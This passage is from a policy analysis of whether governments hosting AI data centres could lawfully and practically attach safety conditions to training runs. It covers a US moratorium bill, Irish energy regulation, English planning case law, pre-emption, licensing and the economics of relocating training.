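Under the bill, existing data centres could keep running and developers could keep training in them. The bill sets no limit on the size of a training run and requires no notice, risk assessment or outside test before one begins. It would not itself create the federal review of AI products, which is one of the things Congress would have to enact before construction could resume.

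Even then, the review would apply to products before their release. A developer could finish a dangerous model in an existing data centre and use it inside the company for months without releasing anything. A safety condition on the training run would cover this period, but the bill doesn't contain one.

A halt to construction would still slow AI development, because companies need new sites to keep increasing the compute they train with. At first, a company could move machines from serving customers to training its next model, but it would lose revenue and could not keep doing this for long.

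### Would construction move abroad?

The obvious objection is that companies would build elsewhere. In March 2026, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (Daly, 2026) reported that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum had compared a moratorium to waving a "surrender flag" to China. John Fetterman, a Democratic senator, agreed and refused to "help hand the lead in AI to China".

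The bill's export clause would require the commerce secretary to ban exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and data storage for use in AI data centres, or in large-scale AI work elsewhere, to any country without laws comparable to those the bill demands from Congress. The ban would also cover re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country. A company in Johor, for example, could not avoid the ban by buying covered American chips from another firm in Malaysia.

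*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, argues that the act would stop a global race to build an AI "that destroys the planet". Supporters reason that companies won't slow down alone. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would back a pause if other companies and countries also paused, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said much the same about other countries slowing down. The sponsors think the United States can produce that joint slowdown by itself if it stops building data centres and withholds its hardware from everyone who keeps building them.

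The export ban is a better answer than critics of the moratorium usually acknowledge. Data centres abroad depend heavily on American chip designs, so a developer that moved its construction to Ireland or Malaysia would struggle to fill the building with chips. China, however, makes its own AI chips, and an export ban would give it another reason to make more. The clause also covers hardware but not the renting of computers, so developers could still use chips that were already abroad.

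The ban would begin on the day the bill became law, before Congress had passed any of the laws that other countries were supposed to match. Hardly any country would qualify. Even the European Union, which has a broad AI law, doesn't give local communities a veto over data centres or have a scheme for sharing AI companies' wealth. If the commerce secretary read "comparable" loosely, the ban might reward countries that regulated AI safety, but a strict reading would cut them off along with countries that didn't.

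Under the clause, the United States would use its chips to tell Ireland and Malaysia what laws to pass. Supporters of host-state conditions hope for the reverse, that Ireland or Malaysia could use its land and electricity to influence American developers.

### The bill's progress in Congress

Sanders's bill went to the Senate commerce committee in March 2026. Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version with nine other Democrats on 24 June (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Its main provisions match the Senate bill's. Two House committees received it, and both versions were still in committee in late August. If the current Congress doesn't pass them before it ends in early January 2027, they will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

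They may find more allies by then. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reports that the Republican senator Josh Hawley called for a moratorium on data centres after his party's heavy losses in November's midterm elections, and urged colleagues to act before they lost their majority. Sanders told Democrats that they had "no more excuses". The Democratic senator Raphael Warnock supports a moratorium in Georgia, and the Republican Roger Marshall supports local ones.

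Most of this support comes from anger about electricity bills, pollution and tax breaks. Warnock would lift Georgia's moratorium for projects that avoided higher bills, pollution and secret deals, whatever models they trained. Hawley has investigated the risks of autonomous AI, but his February bill would make data centres supply their own power. The economist Matt Hasan told Newsweek that developers should pay the extra costs they cause, and called a national moratorium "blunt and economically costly". If Congress made developers pay those costs, it could satisfy many of the moratorium's supporters without passing any rules on AI safety.

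### From the type of computation to its safety

The mining restrictions show that a government can make access to electricity depend on the type of computation, and that a court may uphold this when the reason is the strain on supply. The officials' judgement was fairly simple, because they had to decide only whether an operator was mining, not whether one mine was more dangerous than another. They could get most of the information they needed from an application form.

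The safety of a training run depends on what the model can do, how the developer tests it and who can get access to it. Much of this changes during the run, and some of it is unknown at the start. None of it appears on an application for 150 MW of power. The American bill's equipment test would help a host find buildings where a large run could take place, and British Columbia's categories might help it identify applicants that intend to work on AI. A host could use either to decide who must notify it of a training run or produce a certificate from a specialist body, but not to judge whether the run is safe.

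The restrictions also worked mostly by refusing or rationing electricity, or charging more for it. Quebec made mining more expensive and British Columbia paused it, but neither told miners how to carry out their calculations. A safety condition would have to regulate how AI developers do their work, and the cryptocurrency restrictions offer no precedent for that.

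## Whether a permitting authority may lawfully demand AI safety measures

British Columbia won its case against Conifex largely because the judges could connect the pause on cryptocurrency mining to the supply of electricity. An AI safety condition has no such connection, so an authority that wanted to impose one would first need a law that lets it act on AI safety grounds. Few permitting laws allow this.

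### Powers granted for a purpose

Courts in Britain, Ireland and other common-law countries apply a proper-purpose rule, under which a public authority may use a power only for the purposes for which the legislature granted it. Where a statute doesn't list those purposes, judges infer them from the statute as a whole. In *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a minister whose discretion looked unlimited still had to use it to further the aims of the Act that granted it.

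A later case, *Wheeler v Leicester City Council* (1985), is closer to AI safety. Leicester's council barred a rugby club from a public recreation ground for a year because some of the club's players had joined a tour of apartheid South Africa. The House of Lords overturned the ban because the club had broken no law and the council was using its control of land to punish the club for not sharing its position. A council would face much the same objection if it withheld a permit because a data centre's tenant trained models lawfully but, in the council's opinion, recklessly.

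The rule allows useful side effects. In 1905 the House of Lords let Westminster's council build underground lavatories with entrances on both sides of a street. Pedestrians could use them to cross under the street, and the council had no power to build a subway, but the lavatories were its real purpose. A host state might get some safety benefit in the same way. Large training runs can cause sudden swings in electricity demand, so a grid company might require operators to announce them in advance, and the notices could also be useful to officials who worry about AI. A court would probably accept the requirement if the grid's engineers needed the notices, but not if that need was a pretext.

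### What Ireland's energy regulator says it cannot do

Ireland's energy regulator, the CRU, has broad power over grid connections on paper. As originally worded, section 34 of the *Electricity Regulation Act, 1999* (Irish Statute Book, 1999) let the CRU tell the grid company what terms to offer, including any matters the CRU considered "necessary or expedient" for making the offer. The grid company could refuse a connection if it satisfied the CRU that providing the extra capacity was not in the public interest. Anyone looking for a legal basis for a safety condition would probably start with these two provisions.

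Both clauses are narrow. The "necessary or expedient" clause covers only matters that help the company make a connection offer, and the public-interest clause is about whether to provide more capacity. Section 34 also forbids unfair discrimination between customers. An AI developer could argue that a duty imposed on training runs, but not on other heavy uses of electricity, was unfair unless the difference mattered to the grid. EU law now also limits the grounds for refusal.

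The CRU reads its powers narrowly. Lynn Boylan, a member of the European Parliament for Dublin, quotes the key passages of its December 2025 decision in a statement on her website (Boylan, *Supreme Court ruling leaves CRU data centre policy legally untenable*). In the decision, the CRU says that no law gives it the function of requiring data centres to reduce or offset their emissions. It could not, for example, make applicants show that they would fully abate their emissions from the day they connected. But section 9(1)(s) of the 1999 Act does give it the function of ensuring that grid connection policy takes account of renewable energy policy. The CRU relies on that clause to require new data centres to match 80% of their demand with renewable electricity.

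In practice the two kinds of requirement overlap, because a company that pays for new wind farms will usually reduce emissions. Philip Lee reports that several groups had asked the CRU to build climate limits into its policy. The CRU tightened the renewables requirement in response, but presented it as renewable energy policy and not as a limit on emissions. One short clause in the Act was therefore enough to support a demand for hundreds of megawatts of wind or solar power, but the Act has no similar clause for AI.

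### The High Court challenge

Friends of the Irish Environment, Friends of the Earth Ireland and the environmental law charity ClientEarth took the CRU to the High Court in April 2026, arguing that the regulator had misunderstood the law. According to ClientEarth's *Irish energy regulator sued over latest data centre decision* (2026), they object that the CRU's policy lets data centres run on fossil fuels for their first six years and leaves back-up generation out of the 80% requirement. They say the policy breaches Ireland's climate law, EU rules on energy efficiency and environmental assessment, and international conventions.

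The climate argument depends on section 15 of the Climate Action and Low Carbon Development Act 2015. As amended in 2021, it requires public bodies to act consistently with the state's climate plans and objectives, so far as practicable. The Supreme Court first interpreted the amended section in early 2026, in a case that arose after the national planning commission refused permission for 13 wind turbines in County Laois. The wind company, Coolglass, argued that the section created a strong presumption in favour of renewable energy projects.

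The judges rejected that argument but still ruled against the commission. Irish Legal News reports in *Supreme Court* that they described an enforceable duty that leaves public bodies some latitude. A court must ask whether a decision is within the range that is consistent, as far as practicable, with the climate objectives. The commission erred by treating a conflict with the county's development plan as a sufficient reason to refuse, without properly considering whether the climate benefits justified an exception.

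Both sides of the data-centre dispute can find support in the Coolglass judgment. A&L Goodbody's *ALG advises Coolglass Wind Farm Limited in successful Supreme Court defence* emphasises that the duty concerns outcomes and requires more than having regard to the climate. Addleshaw Goddard's *Coolglass clarified* (2026) emphasises that public bodies apply the climate objectives within their existing functions, which is close to the CRU's position.

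Boylan replies that the CRU doesn't need a new function, because it could refuse connections that don't fit the climate plans. TechCentral.ie's *Even when its not about data centres its about data centres* quotes another critic saying that the regulator must use its existing powers consistently with reducing emissions. This is a good answer to the CRU's claim that it lacks authority, because the CRU already has some form of power to refuse connections, even if it may not have the power to order a particular measure.

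The High Court began hearing the case in mid-November, according to The Irish Times' *High Court begins hearing challenge to data centre energy policy* (2026). The CRU's lawyers denied that it had broken climate law and said its primary role was to protect the security of the electricity supply (The Irish Times, *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework*, 2026). No judgment had been reported by early December. The judgment may not settle how far the CRU's powers extend, because the judge could strike down the policy on other grounds, for instance that the CRU should have carried out an environmental assessment first.

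An earlier case suggests the groups will find it hard to win. In 2024 the planning commission approved six data-centre buildings near Ennis, County Clare, with a 120 MW gas-powered energy centre. Two environmental organisations and three individuals challenged the approval. William Fry notes that the High Court rejected every ground of the challenge, and that this was the first time it had applied the Coolglass test to a project that causes emissions. The Irish Times' *Supreme Court rejects application to appeal plan for data centre in Ennis* (2026) reported in October that the challengers could not take the case further.

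Climate concerns can still defeat a project when the planning authorities themselves accept them. A US company's proposed data centre in County Mayo lost its permission over such concerns in September, according to The Irish Times' *Data centre opposed by author Sally Rooney has planning overturned* (2026). Rooney, a novelist, had also objected to the computing itself, arguing that much of what data centres do is "pointless" advertising, but the reported reason for the decision was the climate.

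An AI safety condition would have a much weaker legal basis than an emissions cap. Irish climate law binds public bodies across the state, and a judge can compare a regulator's decision with official climate plans, yet the CRU still denies that it can cap emissions. If the CRU wins, regulators will have good reason to stay within the functions listed in their own statutes. If the environmental groups win on their climate argument, it will be because climate law adds a duty to those functions, and Ireland has no equivalent duty on AI safety. In either case, the CRU would almost certainly need new legislation before it could ask how a developer tests its models.

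### A risk assessment as a planning condition

Suppose an English council approves a 200 MW data centre on the condition that nobody begins a training run of more than 10^26 FLOP there until the council has approved a written assessment of the model's risks. This condition would be unlikely to meet the six tests in the government's guidance. Because the guidance builds on case law, a minister could not solve the problem by rewriting the guidance.

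The leading case is *Newbury District Council v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1980). A company had permission to store synthetic rubber in two old aircraft hangars, on condition that it removed the hangars at the end of 1972. The House of Lords held that a planning condition must serve a planning purpose, fairly and reasonably relate to the development the council is permitting, and not be so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have imposed it. The condition was invalid because the company had asked only to use the hangars as a warehouse, and demolishing them had too little to do with that use.

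The risk assessment would probably fail to show a planning purpose. Planning law deals with the use of land, and training a model uses land in much the same way as other heavy computing. The council could reply that it may consider danger to the public, as councils do when someone wants to build homes beside a gas store that could explode. But the location affects how dangerous a gas store is, because an explosion hurts people nearby, while a dangerous model could harm people anywhere, regardless of where the developer trained it.

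The condition relates to what happens in the building, so it is more closely connected to the development than the demolition of the Newbury hangars was. The council would still have to explain why permission for a data centre raised a problem that the assessment would solve. It could more easily justify requiring fences and guards to stop thieves from reaching the machines, because those measures concern the site itself. They might also protect a valuable model from theft.

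Even if a court accepted the purpose, it might find the condition too vague or impossible to enforce. "The model's risks" could mean anything from racist answers to human extinction. To enforce the condition, the council would need to know how much computation a tenant had used, which it could not determine precisely from a site visit or an electricity bill.

A developer could not avoid these difficulties by offering safety measures voluntarily. In *R (Wright) v Resilient Energy Severndale Ltd* (2019), a company seeking to build a wind turbine in Gloucestershire offered to give 4% of its turnover to a local community fund. The council took the offer into account and wrote it into the permission. The UK Supreme Court upheld a decision to quash the permission because the donation did not affect the use of the land, and a company may not buy planning permission. An offer to pay for independent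 tests of every model trained on a site is more closely related to the site than a community fund is, but a council that gave it weight would take a serious legal risk.

The government had encouraged community benefits of this kind, and the judges were asked to adapt the law to that policy. They refused because the meaning of a relevant planning consideration is a question of law, which policy cannot change. A ministerial statement that councils should consider AI safety would therefore give them little protection against legal challenge.

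Ministers may have slightly more freedom over nationally significant projects, because the Planning Act 2008 lets the Secretary of State weigh any matter that is "important and relevant" to the decision. Clark and colleagues report that the government has published a draft national policy statement with criteria for data centres. The Act requires ministers to follow such statements in most cases, so a paragraph on AI safety would carry more weight in one than in ordinary guidance. A company could still argue that the Act is about building infrastructure and doesn't extend to the models that customers train in it.

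Relying on a voluntary pledge outside the permission would not work either. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Government concedes judicial review over "serious logical error" in data centre approval*, the British government gave up defending one approval after accepting that the permission did not secure all the environmental measures it relied on, which included joining an industry pact on low-carbon energy. A council that approved a site because its tenant had signed a safety pledge would make a similar mistake, and would also be relying on a consideration that planning law probably excludes.

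### Hosts inside a federation

A state or province may lose its power to impose a condition because federal law has taken over the subject, which American lawyers call pre-emption. *Pacific Gas and Electric v State Energy Resources Conservation Commission* (1983) shows how much a state can do when the federal government controls safety but not land or electricity.

In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of their most dangerous waste. Two electricity companies objected that Congress had given the federal government control over nuclear safety. The US Supreme Court agreed that a state could not halt construction out of concern about radiation, but held that states kept their traditional authority over whether a power plant was needed, what it would cost and how it would use land. California said it feared the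 expense of reactors with nowhere to send their waste, and the court accepted this economic reason without investigating whether the state had another motive.

An American state could use the same reasoning to stop or limit data centres because of electricity prices, even if Congress took over AI safety regulation completely. The case offers much less support for a safety condition, because a state would struggle to find an economic reason for asking whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

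Judges also don't always accept a state's stated reason for a law. In *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee v Shumlin* (2013), a federal appeals court struck down Vermont laws that let the legislature block a nuclear plant's continued operation. Legislators had said enough about radiation to convince the court that safety was their real concern. A state that wanted to restrict AI data centres to protect the grid would be unwise to have its legislators repeatedly cite the dangers of rogue AI on the record.

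Congress took control of nuclear safety by statute, and President Trump's administration has sought a federal law that would override many state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and put some of their broadband funding at risk. It also called for a draft law to override state rules that conflict with the administration's policy. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so a state's AI rules stand until Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

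Under the order, the proposed federal law must not override state laws on data-centre infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. Such a law would leave states free to set resource conditions but remove much of their power to set safety conditions. A state that put an AI safety rule in a data-centre permit might argue that the infrastructure exception covers the rule, but the federal government could reply that it really regulates AI models.

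Until then, American host states have one legal advantage. The order directs the task force to argue that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. That argument is weaker against a state that regulates training runs on its own territory than against one that regulates models trained elsewhere. A county has less freedom to regulate than a state because it has only the powers the state gives it.

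EU law similarly limits Ireland's power to set AI safety conditions. The preamble to the EU's AI Act says that the Act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly allows it. But the Act mostly doesn't cover research and development before a model reaches the market. Ireland could argue that it is therefore free to set conditions on training, while a developer would point to the word "development" in the preamble. Because the law is unclear, an Irish safety law would probably end up before the EU's Court of Justice.

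### Changing the permitting law

The simplest way for a national legislature to authorise a safety condition is to add AI safety to the purposes of an existing permit. Ireland could add a clause, beside section 9(1)(s), requiring grid connection policy to take account of a national AI safety policy. The CRU could then ask for a certificate from a specialist body, as it now asks for proof of renewable electricity. EirGrid already has an application process, annual reports and the power to reduce a site's supply, so the state would not need a new system of sanctions.

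An AI safety condition would have the same limits as the permit it was attached to. It would bind only the operator, and it might not apply to a site that generated all its own electricity. Enforcing AI policy could also leave an energy regulator with less time to keep the electricity supply reliable.

A permitting authority could not impose new safety conditions on data centres that already have connections unless the law allowed it. The legislature could reopen their agreements, but owners would probably claim that the state had interfered with their property. A court would then weigh the burden on the company against the public benefit. Requiring an existing site to report large training runs would be fairly easy to defend because the burden on the owner would be small. Cutting the supply of a site that had met every condition when it was built would be much harder to justify.

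### Licensing large training runs

A legislature could instead leave the permits unchanged and require a licence for training runs above a certain size. Britain similarly requires a company that wants to run a nuclear plant to get planning permission for the buildings and a separate nuclear site licence. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, the licensing authority can add safety conditions at any time, so it doesn't have to foresee every problem before construction.

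A training licence could bind the developer directly, even if the developer only rented the machines. It would also cover existing data centres better than a permit can, because the law would apply to each new training run, whatever the age of the building. An operator would therefore have little basis to complain that the state had changed the terms of an old planning permission. Anyone who wanted to use a converted site such as Meta's Prometheus for a large enough run would need a licence.

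To run a training licence, the host would need people who could judge the applications. An office without them would either approve everything or take so long that it created a moratorium by accident, as Ireland's 2021 criteria did for grid connections. The legislature would also have to choose a threshold and update it as developers use more compute and find ways to do more with less. If Congress overrode state AI laws, an American state could not defend the licence as some other kind of rule, because it is openly a safety rule.

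### Conditions in a contract

A government that owns land, sells power or pays subsidies can ask for safety measures in return. A lease could require the operator to admit outside testers and to rent machines only to developers that accept the same terms. This can be quick because the government may not need a new law. The two sides can also work out details that would be awkward to put in a statute. Singapore's research partnerships and British Columbia's points for data sovereignty show that companies will compete for scarce power on terms that cover more than resource use.

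The proper-purpose rule binds a public body even when it owns the land, as the case against Leicester's council showed. The rule also applies to purchasing. In *R v Lewisham London Borough Council, ex parte Shell UK* (1988), an English court ruled against a council that had boycotted Shell's products to put pressure on the company over South Africa. Central governments usually have more freedom than councils to choose their contracts, but a public utility with a duty to serve everyone cannot make its service conditional on safety promises.

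An American state could also lose a safety condition in a contract if Congress overrode the state's AI laws and a court decided that the condition was a form of regulation. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v Gould* (1986), Wisconsin had refused to buy from companies that repeatedly broke federal labour law, and said that it was only choosing its suppliers. The US Supreme Court held that the state was regulating labour relations, which it had no power to do.

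The terms also have to be clear. Lawyers told Law360, in *UK Data Centre Covenant May Cloud Investment Decisions*, that uncertainty about the conditions in Britain's Data Centre Covenant could complicate investment. "Responsible AI development" would be a worse term than any of the covenant's tests, because a company could not estimate the cost of complying and a government could not prove a breach.

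Only companies that want what the government is offering will sign a contract. Operators of existing data centres can refuse until they need something new, such as more power, a longer lease or another tax break. That may happen soon, because the industry expands its sites quickly. But a developer that is content with its present site, or can buy private land and generate its own electricity, never has to sign.

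## Whether developers would accept a condition or train somewhere else

A developer that rejects a host state's terms still needs a data centre with the power and chips for training. Most of these are in the United States, so Ireland or Johor would be competing with American sites. How much they could ask of a developer depends on what it would lose by training at an American site instead.

### Where training capacity stands in 2026

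A 2025 census of cloud regions, which updates one from 2023, found AI chips in 132 of 225 regions, across 33 countries, according to ITPro. Both censuses counted regions rather than the number of chips in them.

Estimates of total capacity are more informative. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, estimates each region's share of advanced AI computing in 2025. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) identifies individual AI sites and projects their capacity to 2030. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about Europe's place in AI, extends to 2031. The last column of the table is the remainder after subtracting the American and Chinese shares.

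| Estimate | United States | China | All other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips-Robins and colleagues, 2025 | about 75% | 14% | about 11% |
| *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, 2030 | 73% | about 5% | about 22% |
| Europe 2031, 2031 | just under 70% | about 15% | about 16% |

The three estimates use different definitions, and China's share depends heavily on the unit. Europe 2031 puts China's current share at about 11% by power but only 5% by computing capacity, because Chinese chips do less computing per watt. Even in the estimate most generous to them, all other possible host states combined have less than a quarter of the total.

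The largest sites are even more concentrated in the United States. It has the five biggest today and the five with the largest planned capacity, each of which should exceed 1,500 MW by 2028, according to Epoch AI. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together seem to have less computing power than the one at New Carlisle, Indiana. The main exception under construction is in Abu Dhabi. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects the first 200 MW there in December 2026 and 1,000 MW by January 2028.

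### What Ireland and Johor host

Ireland seems to host mainly cloud services and inference. Europe 2031 finds most of Europe's present AI capacity in the Nordic countries, and Ireland is not among the eight countries on its list of the largest clusters expected by 2031. Europe should have about 2,000 MW of AI capacity by the end of 2026. Ireland's data centres of all kinds have contracts for about that much power, so if many of them were AI sites, Ireland would account for much of Europe's total. Some ordinary cloud data centres probably contain AI chips that the database misses, though not enough for a frontier training run.

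According to the think tank interface, Europe also has too few frontier developers, which large training clusters often rely on as their main customers.

Johor is a more serious candidate. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates that the state's largest AI site reached 473 MW of IT power in October 2026, with computing capacity equal to about 584,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 40% of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time.

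A site of this size could carry out a frontier training run, at least by 2025 standards. Its chips can perform about 1.16×10^21 operations a second at 8-bit precision. If the whole site worked on one run at a third of that speed, it would match the 5×10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4 in about 15 days. At 16-bit precision, which is roughly half as fast, it would need about a month. It is not publicly known whether anyone has done this.

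More is known about some of Malaysia's other users. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenAI taps Firmus for Malaysia data center capacity* that OpenAI signed a multi-year agreement in September 2026 for dedicated capacity at two Malaysian sites run by the Australian company Firmus. Chinese companies also use Malaysian data centres. The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that TikTok's owner is installing the chips through a cloud company, partly for AI research. Tan (2026) reports in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* that the New York Times found another firm was running Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor.

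These reports show that leading developers have machines in Malaysia, though none establishes that a company trained a leading model there. That makes a safety condition in Johor worth debating, while one in Ireland might have nothing to apply to.

### Why training moves more easily than inference

Data centres used to benefit greatly from being near their users. Fortune gives the examples of online gaming, stock trading and video streaming, where milliseconds matter. Inference also benefits somewhat from being near users, because a customer is waiting for the answer. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes training as far less dependent on location.

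The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that the delay between a user and a distant server makes little difference to most uses of AI today. They expect it to matter more for self-driving cars, industrial robots and live translation. For now, laws that require companies to process certain data inside a country may do more than distance to keep inference local.

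Training can take place far from a model's users because no one is waiting for a response. The developer copies its data to the site once, and the finished model is a file. A model with a trillion one-byte parameters takes up one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second link could send abroad in about 13 minutes. The saved state of an unfinished run is several times larger, but a developer could still transfer it within hours and continue training elsewhere if suitable machines were available.

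### What holds training in place

The main difficulty is finding those machines. A Wall Street analyst told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that "power rules everything right now", and much of the equipment that supplies it is scarce. Large transformers take more than two years to arrive in North America, and GE Vernova, a leading maker of gas turbines, has sold out through 2028. A developer that left a host state over a safety condition and started building in the United States would wait about two years for its first working chips.

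A developer that rejects a host state's condition could rent existing data-centre capacity elsewhere. Epoch AI argues that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the frontier developers, so a rich one could outbid other customers for some of it. This may become harder, because the leading companies may take a much larger share of compute within a few years. For now, the option to rent limits what a host can demand from a company that can afford to pay more elsewhere.

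Laws that restrict moving data give host states only limited help in keeping developers from training elsewhere. European law restricts sending personal data abroad, which can keep a bank's or hospital's records in Europe. It does little to keep a general training run there, because developers already store most of their training data in other countries. Copyright law can even push training away, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that it may make frontier training difficult in some places.

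US export controls on chips do more to limit where developers can train, especially Chinese developers. ByteDance can't lawfully move the chips it uses in Malaysia to China, so it has fewer alternatives to Malaysia than OpenAI does. Johor might therefore get more safety concessions from a Chinese company than from an American one. But Washington can remove that leverage by tightening its controls. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports that new American restrictions on exporting chips and using them remotely threaten Malaysian projects that depend on Chinese demand.

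Companies can also evade export controls. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports trade data consistent with companies having smuggled more than $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia. A host state should therefore not assume that chips will stay where a company first installed them.

### Spreading one run across several sites

A developer can split a training run between host states. *Data Centers 2026*, from the newsletter datacenterrichness, describes training across several buildings and campuses as a growing focus for the industry. Google has clusters of campuses around Omaha, Nebraska, and Columbus, Ohio. The Omaha cluster includes sites across the state line in Council Bluffs, Iowa, so a run that used the whole cluster would have two host states.

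These campuses are close together. Epoch AI's 23-site sketch covers a much greater distance, but it stays within the United States and is only a calculation. Neither example shows that a developer would split one training run between Malaysia and Texas, which would mean relying on an undersea cable and satisfying two national governments.

If long-distance training became routine, more governments would have part of a run on their territory, but each would have less to bargain with. Suppose a developer spreads a 100-day run evenly over ten sites in ten countries, and one host makes a demand the developer won't accept. Without that site, the run would take about 11 days longer. The delay would be expensive, but the developer might prefer it to letting a foreign government stop the run.

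Companies also use different sites for different jobs, which requires no new technology. A developer can train models at a data centre in Texas and serve customers from one in Johor.

### What a delay costs

To estimate what companies would pay for speed, Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a hypothetical 100 MW AI data centre in ten countries, not including Ireland or Malaysia. They added up costs, taxes and revenue over twelve years, plus a final value for the business, and discounted future amounts by about 6% a year. They assumed that the company replaces its chips every four years.

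The American version of the data centre is worth roughly $10 billion, and a one-year delay reduces that value by about $550 million. Most of the loss comes from discounting. If every cost and every dollar of revenue arrived a year later, the project would be worth $10 billion ÷ 1.06, or about $9.43 billion.

By comparison, doubling the price of electricity would cost the same site $441 million, and losing typical state tax incentives would cost $338 million. Fast approval from a host is therefore worth more to a developer than cheap power.

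Phillips-Robins and colleagues also put the annual loss at more than $500 million. Spread evenly, $500 million is about $42 million a month, or $1.4 million a day. The model's losses are not quite even, since a three-month delay costs $178 million, or $59 million a month, and the researchers warn that discounting by whole years makes such results change in jumps. The $42 million figure is good enough for a rough comparison.

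Training-run audits have no standard price. Suppose one costs $10 million, enough to pay 25 specialists $400,000 each. A week's delay would cost the company as much. An audit done during construction would cost about 0.1% of the project's $10 billion value. If the host refused to connect the site for three months while the auditors finished, the delay would cost nearly 18 times as much as the audit.

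However, a developer could lose more than the fee. Auditors might see its trade secrets or find something embarrassing, and a host with the power to stop a training run could delay its next model by months while competitors carried on. The Carnegie estimate omits most of these risks because it values a data centre by the rent its chips could earn. Developers would therefore probably accept a duty to give notice or pay for an audit much more readily than a rule that let officials halt training.

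### Fast hosts and slow hosts

A host is in the best position to impose a condition if developers can otherwise get a data centre running there quickly. The table uses the model's estimates of the time from a project's announcement, or the start of construction, to its first working chips. It values each country's lead or lag at $42 million a month for a 100 MW site and ignores all other differences between countries.

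| Host | Months to first operation | Value of the difference from the United States |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 | $84 million gain |
| United States | 24 | None |
| United Kingdom | 34 | $420 million loss |
| South Korea | 40 | about $670 million loss |
| Germany | 42 | about $760 million loss |

When the model includes taxes, power prices and other factors, the Emirates come out about 3.5% ahead of the United States, or roughly $350 million on a $10 billion project. The Emirates could therefore require a $10 million audit and remain well ahead. But Iranian attacks damaged Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, and in the paper's scenario of a short war, with a six-month delay and higher insurance costs, the Emirates fall about 1.7% behind.

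Data centres also seem quick to build in Johor. Epoch AI estimates that the first two buildings at Nusajaya were running by the end of 2024, no more than 19 months after workers began to clear the land. Those buildings totalled only 50 MW, and Johor has tightened its rules since. But a developer that wanted capacity soon would have good reason to accept a condition there that was easy to meet, especially if refusing it meant joining a queue elsewhere.

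Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend that governments offer faster approval to projects that use clean energy or invest in the grid. They argue that governments able to shorten the wait would have "significant flexibility to shape the bargains they strike". Approval six months sooner would be worth about $250 million to the owner of a 100 MW site. Their recommendation doesn't cover AI safety, but a host could add a safety commitment to the requirements for faster approval, and a company that objected could wait in the ordinary queue.

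Ireland has much less to offer, because a new site could wait until the mid-2030s for power. An extra $10 million would add almost nothing to the cost of such a long wait, but developers with a choice would already have taken their training elsewhere.

Companies that still want to build in Ireland presumably need to be there, perhaps to serve European customers or comply with data laws. Many would readily sign a condition on frontier training because they don't plan to do any. A slow host could therefore collect many signatures without affecting any training run.

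### The obsolescing bargain

A developer is freer to choose another location before it has spent money on a site than afterwards. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described this change for companies that extracted raw materials abroad. Before a mining company digs, it can compare several countries, and their governments offer low taxes and long concessions to attract it. Once it has paid for a mine that it can't move, the government can raise taxes or demand a new contract. The company will usually stay as long as it earns more than it would by leaving. Vernon called the original deal an obsolescing bargain because its terms go out of date once the investment has succeeded.

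Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that governments can more easily regulate, inspect and negotiate with a company that has sunk capital into data centres in their territory than with one that serves customers from another continent. Brookings treats the same effect as a danger to the United States, which might struggle to escape a host's influence because moving data centres is so expensive.

A developer can move much of the computing equipment in a data centre, whereas a mine is fixed in place. That equipment makes up about 80% of the initial investment, according to Bank of America figures that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite. At the cost per megawatt that Epoch AI estimates for Nusajaya, a 100 MW site would cost about $3.8 billion, including about $3 billion for computing equipment. The remaining $760 million or so would pay for the building, power supply and cooling, which are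 much harder to move.

Before it gets a permit, a company has paid for little more than designs, applications and perhaps an option on the land. It can apply in several places at once and reject the worst offer. The host has the most legal freedom at this stage, but it can ask for no more than its site's advantage over the next best one. Johor's advantage might be a few months of time, and Ireland might have none for training.

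Vernon's argument is strongest before the power is connected. At that point, the company has spent up to $760 million on a building it can't use without electricity. Starting again elsewhere in the United States would take about two years, which at $42 million a month would cost another $1 billion. A $10 million audit is small by comparison, and the company would probably accept a far more expensive condition.

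Even so, a host would be unwise to impose a new condition on a finished building. The condition would run into the legal obstacles described earlier, and it would alarm lenders. Hsiao reported that seven banks provided the second half of DayOne's financing for Johor in October. They might charge more for the next loan if Johor became known for adding conditions after investors had committed their money. A host can avoid most of this by stating the condition in the original permit and checking compliance before turning on the power. The company then knows the terms from the start, and ignoring them would delay its opening when a delay would cost it the most money.

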